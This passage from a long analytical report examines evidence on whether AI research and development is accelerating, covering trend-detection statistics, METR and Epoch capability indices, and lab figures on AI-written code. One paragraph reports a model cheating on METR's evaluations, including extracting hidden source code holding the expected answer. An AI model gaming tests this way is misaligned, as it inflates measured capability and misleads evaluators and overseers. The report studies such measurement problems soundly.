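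He wanted to know whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold or slow to OpenAI's rate. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion, up from more than $20 billion in 2025. If that is right, OpenAI grew about as much in nine months as it would have in a year at its old rate, so the industry's acceleration no longer came only from Anthropic's growing share. But higher revenue also pays for more compute, so it supports the investment explanation at least as much as self-acceleration.

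**Researcher productivity.** In February, the median researcher at Anthropic reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6. For Mythos, the average reported gain was fourfold. Todd distrusted these figures, partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate their gains, and preferred an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Because progress also needs compute, Todd calculated that a gain of that size would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.2 times as fast.

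His two figures imply that overall speed rises with roughly the 0.39th power of uplift. By that rule, a fourfold uplift gives 1.7 times the pace, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of less than double. Making six months of progress in two months would need about a 17-fold uplift, far more than anyone claimed. The researchers who built Mythos had also worked with earlier and weaker models. This was Todd's main reason for thinking that AI had not caused the jump, and it is a good one, although the rule assumes that coding help and compute combine in the same way at every level of uplift.

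A pace of 1.9 would need an uplift of only about five. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold uplift by October, which METR considered very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, argued from the eightfold growth in Anthropic's merged code that the true uplift exceeded two, but noted that colleagues disagreed. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Todd could therefore have been right about Mythos, even if AI became the main cause a few months later.

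**Compute prices.** If AI workers become as useful as people, companies should bid up the price of the chips that run them. Todd put the rent of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $2 an hour, and estimated that it could run ten workers at the level of GPT-5. Each would cost 20 cents an hour, against about $50 for a typical American office worker. The price of compute had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it had risen by 30% in the previous four months, leaving it 46% above the old trend.

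Todd was unsure whether this was a temporary effect of popular products such as Claude Code or the start of a lasting rise. Even if the rise lasted, its cause would be unclear, because customers who use AI for ordinary office work bid for the same chips as laboratories that use it for research. The popularity of one coding product could have raised both Anthropic's revenue and the price of compute, so the two indicators may not be independent evidence.

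METR's inspectors later had access to far more data, including Anthropic's figures on algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and spending on agents. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version still had "multiple plausible interpretations", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

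## How much data it takes to detect a change of pace

Researchers have to establish that a trend got steeper before they can explain why. Individual models fall above or below the trend line, so two or three good releases in a row can look like a faster pace. The time needed to tell a real change from luck depends on the size of the speed-up, how widely models scatter around the line, and how often new ones come out.

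### The error of a fitted slope

Analysts usually estimate the pace by fitting a straight line to the points. If the same period could happen again with the same underlying pace, the models would scatter differently and the fitted slope would come out a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a straight line it is

σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here σ is the scatter, or the typical distance of a point from the line, *t* is each model's release date in years, t̄ is the average release date, and Σ means a sum over all the models. About two-thirds of fitted slopes fall within one standard error of the true slope, and about 95% fall within two.

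The formula works like a ruler laid across slightly misplaced dots. A small misplacement tilts the ruler a lot if the dots are one centimetre apart, but very little if they are ten centimetres apart.

Suppose a capability index has a scatter of 2 points, and eight models are released at even intervals, with a year between the first and the last. Their release dates lie about 0.5, 0.36, 0.21 and 0.07 years on either side of the middle of that year. The squares of those eight distances add up to 0.86, whose square root is 0.93, so the standard error of the yearly pace is 2 / 0.93, or about 2.2 points a year.

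If the index had been rising by 15 points a year, close to the ECI's recent pace, a doubling of that pace would add another 15 points a year. That is almost seven standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. A speed-up of 1.5 times would add 7.5 points and be fairly clear, while one of 1.3 times would add 4.5 and be barely detectable. With only four releases over half a year, the standard error is about 5.4 points, and anything much smaller than a doubling can't be distinguished from the scatter.

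A common rule counts a speed-up as detected when the estimated pace is at least two standard errors above the old pace. A true speed-up of exactly two standard errors would be detected only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. For an 80% chance of detection, the true speed-up has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The last column of the table shows how long it takes to reach that 80% chance if a new model comes out every seven or eight weeks, as in the example.

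| Speed-up | Extra points a year | Standard errors after half a year (4 releases) | Standard errors after a year (8 releases) | Months until an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 30 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 3 |
| 2× | 15 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 7 |
| 1.5× | 7.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 1.3× | 4.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 15 |
| 1.2× | 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 21 |

Collecting data for longer helps more than having more releases in the same period. Doubling the year's releases from eight to sixteen would cut the standard error by only about a quarter, while a second year with eight more releases would cut it by more than half.

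The table treats the old pace as known exactly, which makes little difference here. An old trend fitted to 16 releases over the previous two years has a standard error of 0.8, which raises the standard error of the comparison from 2.2 to 2.3. The scatter matters more, since doubling it makes detection take about 1.6 times as long. An analyst who estimates the scatter from the same eight points should require a difference of about 2.4 standard errors instead of two.

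### Errors that persist

The formula assumes that good or bad luck with one model has no effect on the next. That is reasonable if a model happens to suit the benchmarks in the index. But if a laboratory happens to find better training data, its later models benefit too, and the trend continues from a higher level. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each value equals the previous one plus a steady step and a random shock, and the shocks accumulate because they never fade.

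*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested this model on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. From a range of past dates, it forecast each cost up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, then compared about 6,400 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as a random walk predicts. On average, the random walk also forecast better than a line with independent errors. Most of the series had only 15 or 20 points, too few to show whether shocks persisted in any one of them, so the paper pooled them.

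In a random walk, the estimate of the slope depends only on the first and last points, so more frequent releases don't make it more precise. Suppose each release in the example brings a lasting shock of about 2 points. The seven shocks between the first model and the eighth typically add up to 2 × √7 points, which makes the standard error 5.3 points a year instead of 2.2. The standard error also falls more slowly, and halving it requires data covering a period four times as long. On these assumptions, it takes about a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of pace, almost four years for a speed-up of 1.5 times, and about eleven years for one of 1.3 times.

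Farmer and Lafond's data suggest that a change of pace is even harder to detect. To match the size of the forecast errors, they had to assume that a shock in one year added another 63% of its size the next year, although averaging the technologies' own estimates gave only 25%. Good years would then tend to follow good years even if the underlying pace were unchanged, which looks like acceleration on a chart. With the higher figure, the error of a slope fitted over many years grows by a further 38%.

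They also found that technologies that improved faster did so less steadily. We can place algorithmic efficiency on their curve by treating the compute needed for a given result as a cost. A technology that improves threefold a year would typically have yearly gains between 1.7-fold and 5-fold on one of the paper's fits, and between 1.3-fold and 7-fold on the other. A ninefold gain, which is double the usual pace on a log scale, would then occur by chance in 2% to 10% of years. These estimates extrapolate beyond the paper's data, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year.

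The errors in capability indices probably include some that fade with the next model, such as luck on particular benchmarks, and some that last, such as improvements in method. The series are too short to show how much of each there is, so the detection times in the table are closer to a best case than to an average one.

### Looking for the break in the data

The rule of two standard errors also assumes that the analyst chose the date of the change in advance, for example because a new tool came into use then. Analysts more often look at the chart and split it where the bend seems sharpest. This amounts to testing many dates and keeping the most extreme result, so random variation is more likely to pass for a real change.

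In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large the difference must be when the date of the break isn't known beforehand. In the simplest case, where the break may lie anywhere in the middle 70% of the series, the largest difference across the possible dates must be about three standard errors. With that threshold and independent errors, detecting a doubling of the pace takes nine months instead of seven, a speed-up of 1.5 times takes 14, and one of 1.3 times takes 19. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to series with several breaks, adding a break only if it passes its own test. The thresholds are accurate for long series but approximate for the few dozen points on a chart of leading AI models.

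Epoch AI used a simpler safeguard in its 2026 study of whether capabilities had accelerated. It compared a straight line with a line that bends once, using a score that improves with a closer fit but worsens with each extra number needed to describe the line. Epoch also fitted each curve to the early data only and checked how well it predicted the later data, because a curve that merely follows the scatter tends to predict poorly. Even so, with so few points, a steady bend and a sudden break can look the same. Several kinds of curve did about equally well on any one metric, so Epoch could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

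Watching more series raises the chance of a false alarm. If a test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, an analyst who watches five unrelated series with no real change has a 23% chance of at least one alarm, and with 20 series the chance is 64%. To bring the chance back to 5% across 20 series, the analyst needs a threshold of about three standard errors for each. Related series, such as two coding benchmarks, raise the chance less than the same number of unrelated ones.

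The same applies to different ways of preparing one series. Epoch's study fitted eight curves to four metrics, each prepared in four ways, for 128 combinations. It reported that its main conclusions held across all four preparations, which is much better evidence than one striking fit. Similar measures can also give different results for a single model. Todd noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success and roughly on it at 80%.

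### Records, release dates and ceilings

Charts of leading models often show only records, the models that scored higher than every earlier one, and this favors models that scored high by luck. If chance variation in scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer among four equally capable models will score about 2.1 points too high on average, and the top scorer among sixteen about 3.5 points too high. If companies quadrupled the number of models they released, the record line would rise by about 1.5 points, more than a month of progress, even if no model had improved.

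A change in release frequency can also distort the trend when an analysis uses the score of the best model available on each day, which stays flat between releases. If the underlying trend rises by 15 points a year and a new model comes out every four months, the best available model is on average two months behind the trend, or 2.5 points. With monthly releases it is only half a month behind, or 0.6 points. Switching from four-monthly to monthly releases would therefore add almost 2 points to the measured gain over the period of the switch. Epoch's study corrected for this in one of its preparations of the data by drawing a sloping line between releases.

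Measurements also become less precise as models approach the top of a test. On ARC-AGI, using Epoch's slope, raising a score from 50% to 51% takes about 0.2 ECI points of capability, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes about 3.4. A couple of mislabelled questions could therefore shift the capability estimate seventeen times as much for a model near the top as for one scoring around 50%. This extra scatter affects the newest models, which would show any speed-up.

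METR's time horizon estimates have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. METR thought the upper limit was probably noise from limited test data. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that METR's Joel Becker said the organisation was "increasingly nervous" about its published measurements. If a trend line gives such estimates the same weight as precise ones, a single uncertain estimate can change its slope.

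Finally, the most recent models may be missing. Epoch AI has no results from the benchmarks it runs itself for models that companies use only internally. If a laboratory keeps its models private for six months, outsiders will detect any speed-up six months later. A change in the delay also changes the apparent pace. If the delay shrinks from six months to three over a year, outsiders see fifteen months of progress in twelve, so progress appears 1.25 times as fast even if the company's pace is constant. Missing models can also hide a real speed-up. According to thezvi, including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, though METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers both.

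### A test with an artificial speed-up

Ho and colleagues tested how well the statistical model behind the ECI detects a change of pace by running it on simulated data, where they knew when the change happened. The capability of the simulated AI models rose steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose several times as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. In their example, 600 models came out over ten years, and each took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers kept only scores between 5% and 95%, which removed most of the ceiling problem.

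They then hid the true capabilities, estimated them from the scores, and fitted a line with one bend to the leading models. The software chose the date of the bend. The method reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by more than a set ratio.

With moderate scatter and every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did. Scatter mattered most, since raising it eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long. That is close to the factor of 4 expected from the formula for the standard error, because at a steady release rate the time needed grows with the two-thirds power of the scatter, and 8^(2/3) is 4.

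The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference in the test. By the formula, an eightfold speed-up should be detectable almost four times sooner than a doubling, because it adds seven times as much to the slope. It was detected only slightly sooner, possibly because no method can detect a change until a few new models have arrived.

Two to three months is much quicker than the seven in the table because the test is easier than real monitoring. The example's scatter of 0.05 capability units corresponds to only about 1.2 ECI points. The artificial trend also bends without jumping, so the new line has to start where the old one ended. In the example with eight releases, fixing the starting point this way would cut the standard error from 2.2 to 1.2. But with real data, it would also make a one-off jump in capability look like a faster pace. Finally, the formula in the paper's appendix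 adds scatter only to models released before the speed-up. That may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the simulation did the same, the new slope was easier to estimate than it should have been.

The method was fast, but it often raised false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the scatter and the length of the period. A fixed ratio does not account for the uncertainty in the new slope. In the earlier example, the pace of an unchanged trend would appear to have at least doubled about 22% of the time after two releases and 6% after three, even with the date of the bend chosen in advance. Letting the software choose the date makes these false alarms more common.

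Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the pace has doubled, and the method never misses a doubling. After an alarm, the probability that the pace has doubled is 23% at the average false-alarm rate, 44% at the lowest and 17% at the highest. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further. They suggest borrowing from sequential testing, which is designed for data that analysts check repeatedly as they arrive. An uncorrected 5% test, repeated after every release, has much more than a 5% chance of raising a false alarm over a year.

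### A gradual speed-up

The artificial data contained one sudden break. Epoch AI acknowledged in its summary of the research that real accelerations might be more gradual and need other methods to detect.

If the pace of 15 points a year doubled gradually over two years instead of overnight, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting the change after about 15 months, under the same favorable conditions as in the table. That is more than twice as long as for a sudden doubling. By then the actual pace would be 1.6 times the old one, but the fitted line would put it at only 1.3 times, because it averages the slow start with the faster end. The estimate would therefore be too low when people began to rely on it.

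Self-acceleration should be gradual, because each improvement in AI has to produce the next. The table below converts the software growth of the example laboratory in the theory section into index points. The conversion again uses the assumptions that training compute grows fivefold a year and that each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points. With eight releases a year, the standard error of each figure would be about 2.2 if errors didn't persist.

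| Points gained on the index | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| One-off fourfold boost to research input | 22 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Feedback with a gain of 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| Feedback with a gain of 1 | 20 | 27 | 39 | 60 |

In the first year, the runaway case is only about one standard error above the trend without AI, and the one-off boost, which fades, looks more alarming. In the second year the runaway case stands out, but a gain of 0.5 is still within one standard error of the trend without AI. Detecting that gain would take roughly three years of data, even though it eventually doubles the growth rate of software. As in the growth-accounting example, steady growth in training compute dilutes the change.

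### False alarms and late alarms

A higher threshold, such as three standard errors instead of two, prevents many false alarms but delays the detection of real changes, and progress continues during the delay. If the pace suddenly doubles and detection takes seven months, the laboratory will have made fourteen months' worth of progress at the old rate by then. The delay matters far more with a gain of 1. By the end of the second year, when the runaway becomes clear on the index, software has improved about 56-fold instead of ninefold.

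The risk of a late alarm matters most to people who expect a fast acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that years of advances could shrink into months or less, and that there might be little time to act. On that view, waiting for statistical certainty could leave too little time to respond. People who expect slower feedback have more reason to wait, because the pace would rise by only a point or two a year while the data improved.

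An alarm is worth acting on when its probability of being right exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a late one. If a late alarm would do ten times as much harm as a false one, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and an alarm with a 23% chance of being right is well above it. If both would do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, and the method of Ho and colleagues would not be enough by itself.

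The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. A noisy signal can justify asking a company for its internal efficiency figures, because a mistaken request does little harm. Halting a training run is much more disruptive, so it needs better evidence. The same reasoning favours looking for partial effects early. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage.

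## The speed-up in public capability scores since 2024

The clearest speed-up in the public data began in 2024, before AI agents did much research. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted a line with one bend to their scores. Of the 5,000 dates tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

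The bend is probably real, but its size and date are uncertain. A bent line fit the data better than a single straight line on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch resampled the data at random, the bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on one measure and in about 80% on the other. Resampling also gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes, and a range of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. In METR's time horizons, Epoch found a smaller speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

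Part of the speed-up is the end of a lull. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, GPT-4 has 126.2 points in March 2023, and the next record holder, Claude 3 Opus, has 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4's 90% interval is 121 to 130, so an overestimate of that one model could account for much of the lull. Either way, the lull lowers the slope of a line fitted to that period, which makes later progress look fast by comparison.

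### METR's doubling times

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table gives the doubling times METR published in January 2026 for its original tasks and for the new set it adopted that month.

| Models included | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
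| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time shrinks with both sets of tasks, but by different amounts. The new set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the others would take.

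The modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 matters less. Cutting the newest horizons by 20% removes about a third of a doubling from a series that had doubled more than seven times since the start of 2024, so the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93.

The speed-up in time horizons measured at 80% success may have ended already. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* saw little progress after GPT-4, then rapid improvement up to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and then a return to the earlier slope at a higher level, which would be a level shift. The essay's author replied that the 50% series had no such clear slowdown and wanted more data before calling it a trend.

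By early 2026, the strongest models could do almost every task in METR's collection. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February, twice that of the leading model two months earlier. But the estimate is uncertain: in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about eleven months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

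The estimate still surprised people who followed the series closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made the month before, of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By February, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, although the essay warns against taking that figure literally.

Mythos Preview then reached 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure, and cheating made measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, but counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make it look less capable.

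METR has since broadened its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speed contest and a set of conceptual arguments. METR's larger November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that the models had designed and considered none of them useful.

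A steady exponential trend is not evidence of a further speed-up. The results on judgement also limit what the older series can show, because AI research includes using judgement to choose what to test.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He finds that, at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they chose harder ones, the measured horizon would grow more slowly than the models improved. But his main point, that the pace of progress may differ between tidy benchmark tasks and messy work, is consistent with METR's own results on judgement.

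### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's first analysis did not compare its bent line with a smooth curve. In April 2026, Epoch compared eight possible shapes for the trend on four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks, from competition to research level, and the fourth was WeirdML V2, in which models write programs under tight limits.

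The eight curves correspond to different accounts of what happened:

- A single straight line means that the pace never changed.
- Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, allow both a jump and a new slope.
- A line that may bend once allows a new slope without a jump.
- Three curves steepen gradually. One adds a logarithmic term to the straight line, one is quadratic and one is a power law.
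- An exponential curve steepens faster, and a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, as the growth equation does when the feedback gain is above 1.

Epoch judged the curves by how well they forecast later models' scores, refitting them each time it added a data point. The first fit used data up to June 2024 for the ECI and up to January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch measured forecast errors over several periods but used forecasts six months ahead as the main test. It also checked whether the ranking changed when it dropped one model or a tenth of the period, and kept any curve that ranked first in at least 5% of these trials as a plausible alternative.

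Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best forecasts on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several steepening curves did nearly as well, so the test alone does not exclude gradual acceleration. The two-line model also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because Epoch already knew that reasoning models had done well when it grouped the models.

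WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained models for WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools. If better research methods had raised every ability, progress on WeirdML should have sped up as well. But the benchmark has only about a year of data before the first reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect.

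### Why reasoning models get most of the credit

The 2024 speed-up looks much like the effect of a new training method. On Epoch's trend lines from September 2026, reasoning models started 4.7 points above the others, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The gains were clearest in programming and mathematics, the subjects best suited to reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first reasoning models and set ten of the thirteen records between September 2024 and June 2026, although it released more models than most of its competitors.

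The date of the bend is compatible with this account, even though the best estimate falls five months before the first reasoning model and the latest date in Epoch's interval is about three weeks before it. Epoch's bent line cannot jump, so it has to start climbing early to reach the higher level in time, and a jump in September can look like a bend the previous spring. If the reasoning line, which rises 14 points a year, is extended backwards, it meets the other line, which rises 6 points a year, in early February 2024.

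Scores also rose faster for models without reasoning, which is harder to explain. The highest score among these models rose by 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. Epoch's figure of 6 points a year averages that rise with the flat year before it. Epoch acknowledges that its division between reasoning models and other models is not clean, because companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer over the same few months. Some of those changes may have improved models that Epoch does not count as reasoning models. The label "reasoning models" therefore covers several changes, and the data cannot show how much each one contributed.

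AI doing research is a much less likely cause, because the tools were too weak at the time. If public scores lag the research by about six months, a break in the trend in April 2024 would have to come from the tools of autumn 2023. GPT-4 then had a time horizon of under four minutes on METR's new tasks. For the first reasoning models, the relevant tools are those of spring 2024, such as Claude 3 Opus, which had a time horizon of about six minutes on the older tasks. Companies have stronger models internally before they release them, but a lead of a few months would not change this conclusion much.

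AI's help would also have had to be very large to explain the speed-up. The slope rose by 7 points a year, equivalent to about 1.6 extra doublings of effective compute a year, or a factor of 3. If training compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. In the example laboratory from the theory section, that takes a fourfold increase in research input. Yet in METR's 2025 experiment, better tools than these made experienced programmers slower.

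If AI had caused the break, the slope should have kept rising after 2024, because the use of AI in research grew enormously between 2024 and 2026. A line through Epoch's six record scores from September 2024 to August 2025 rises by 14.0 points a year, and a line through the eight from August 2025 to June 2026 rises by 16.7. The difference of 2.7 points a year is about 1.3 standard errors if the errors are independent, and fewer if they persist from one score to the next, so it could easily be chance. But a modest amount of help from AI would produce an increase of about the same size.

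### Mythos Preview: a jump or a new slope

Claude Mythos Preview looked like a second break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the score on the company's index rose from about 153 for Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview in 61 days. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, and Epoch's table has no score for it.

Anthropic estimated the change in slope in two ways. If the break came at Opus 4.5, growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it came at Opus 4.6, growth rose 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second estimate depends almost entirely on one new model, Mythos, and one model isn't enough to tell a new slope from a jump. If Anthropic had announced Mythos a month later with the same score, the gain since Opus 4.6 would have been spread over 91 days instead of 61, and the growth rate would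 have been a third lower. Mythos scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, and the delay would have reduced that gap by only 1.3 points, so the gap is the more reliable figure. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster growth would continue.

Besides the human research that Anthropic credited, compute could explain some or possibly all of the jump. If each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points, a model 5.8 points above the line needs about 2.4 times as much compute as the line assumes. A larger model would fit Mythos's fivefold price, and according to leaked information, Mythos belongs to a new class of models larger than Opus.

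Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic trained it with around 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that this is about what Epoch's long-run trend predicts for the largest models, but it may still have been a big step for Anthropic. If so, the jump would be a one-off, and later models would return to the old pace from a higher starting point.

Anthropic's later public models allow a rough check. The table starts from Epoch's score of 150 for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and projects later scores in three ways, using Anthropic's estimates of the old pace, the jump and the faster pace.

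| Model | Actual score | Old pace | Old pace plus a jump of 5.8 | Pace 1.86 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162 | 158 | 164 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 162 | 160 | 166 | 169 |

Fable 5 is closest to the jump and Opus 5 is only slightly above the old pace, so neither supports the faster pace. The check is crude, since Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks from Epoch's and the score for Opus 4.5 could be off by two points in either direction. Opus 4.7's return to the old trend is weaker evidence against the faster pace, because that model came out only nine days after the Mythos announcement, probably too soon for Mythos to have helped much in building it.

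Mythos looked less remarkable next to the whole industry because Anthropic had been behind the industry trend. On Epoch's scale, the Opus models released between November 2025 and May 2026 were two to four points below the trend for record holders, so a model almost six points above Anthropic's own line would have been about two to four points above the industry's. Epoch's 90% range for the next record in early April ran from about 157 to 164, with the trend at 159.6, so Mythos would have been high but within the normal scatter. Fable 5 set a record in June, the first time an Anthropic model had led the public index since the summer of 2024.

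Time horizons could not settle the question either. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Anthropic's jump corresponds to a time horizon of 87 hours, far longer than METR's tasks can measure.

### The public frontier since April 2026

Growth in public scores has not sped up since Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch's trend in late April, and Fable 5 was half a point above it in June. By mid-August no released model had beaten Fable 5, and the record was 2 points below the trend, still within the expected range.

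Epoch's figures end there and leave out later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In November OpenAI published a growth rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, compared with Epoch's 14 since late 2024. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives both figures. The different starting dates may explain the gap, because Epoch's records since August 2025 rise at nearly the same rate as OpenAI's.

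There is no sign of the slowdown that some people expected. *METR Time Horizons*, which attributes the speed-up to larger-scale reinforcement learning, predicted in early 2026 that growth would return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. On this view, the whole period since 2024 is a long level shift. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would still leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

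The index's steady pace needs further explanation only if the gains from reinforcement learning were fading by mid-2026. In that case, something else must have made up for the loss, and AI's help with research is one candidate. The index can't show whether the gains were fading, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

The public data make it unlikely that the pace of the whole industry doubled in the autumn of 2025. A doubling would have raised the record by about 28 points a year, but it rose by 16.7. The standard error is 1.3 if each model's error is independent, or about 4 if errors carry over from one model to the next. Even with the larger standard error, a doubling is about three standard errors away. This applies only to released models, whereas METR calculated its near doubling from Anthropic's models alone, including several that the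 company has not released.

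## What laboratories report about AI's share of their research

Companies' internal records are better evidence of AI's share of research than public scores, which can't show who or what did the work behind them. The records show when AI tools took over a given kind of work and how much of it the tools do. Those dates and shares limit how early and how large the tools' effect can be. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these records, but each company chose its own definitions, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

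### When the help began

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

That starting point limits how much AI could have helped before 2025. If Claude wrote 3% of the code and researchers spent half of their time coding, it saved them about 1.5% of their working time. The 3% may not count the code that staff copied from chatbots by hand, but even several times as much help would be far too little to explain the 2024 speed-up in public scores.

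Anthropic's engineers each added about the same number of lines of code per day from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many. Thomas Kwa of METR puts the figure at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, so more than three-quarters of the increase came in 2026. With a lag of about six months between better tools and better models, most of the effect of this increase should show in models released from the summer of 2026 onwards.

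Anthropic's two figures are not quite consistent. If engineers add eight times as many lines as in 2024 and write 20% of them without Claude, they write 1.6 times as much by hand as they did then, which is hard to believe. Either Claude's share was closer to 90%, or Anthropic counted some AI-written code as human-written. Anthropic also says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

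OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports how long the company's agents run, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. Until June, all the agents in the research organisation together ran for less time than its staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. A second report followed in November, and iXBT gives its figure for October as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. These numbers date the change well, but they measure running time rather than research output. An agent may need a day for something a person would finish in an hour, or the reverse.

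### Anthropic's automation index

Writing code is only part of research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

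Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

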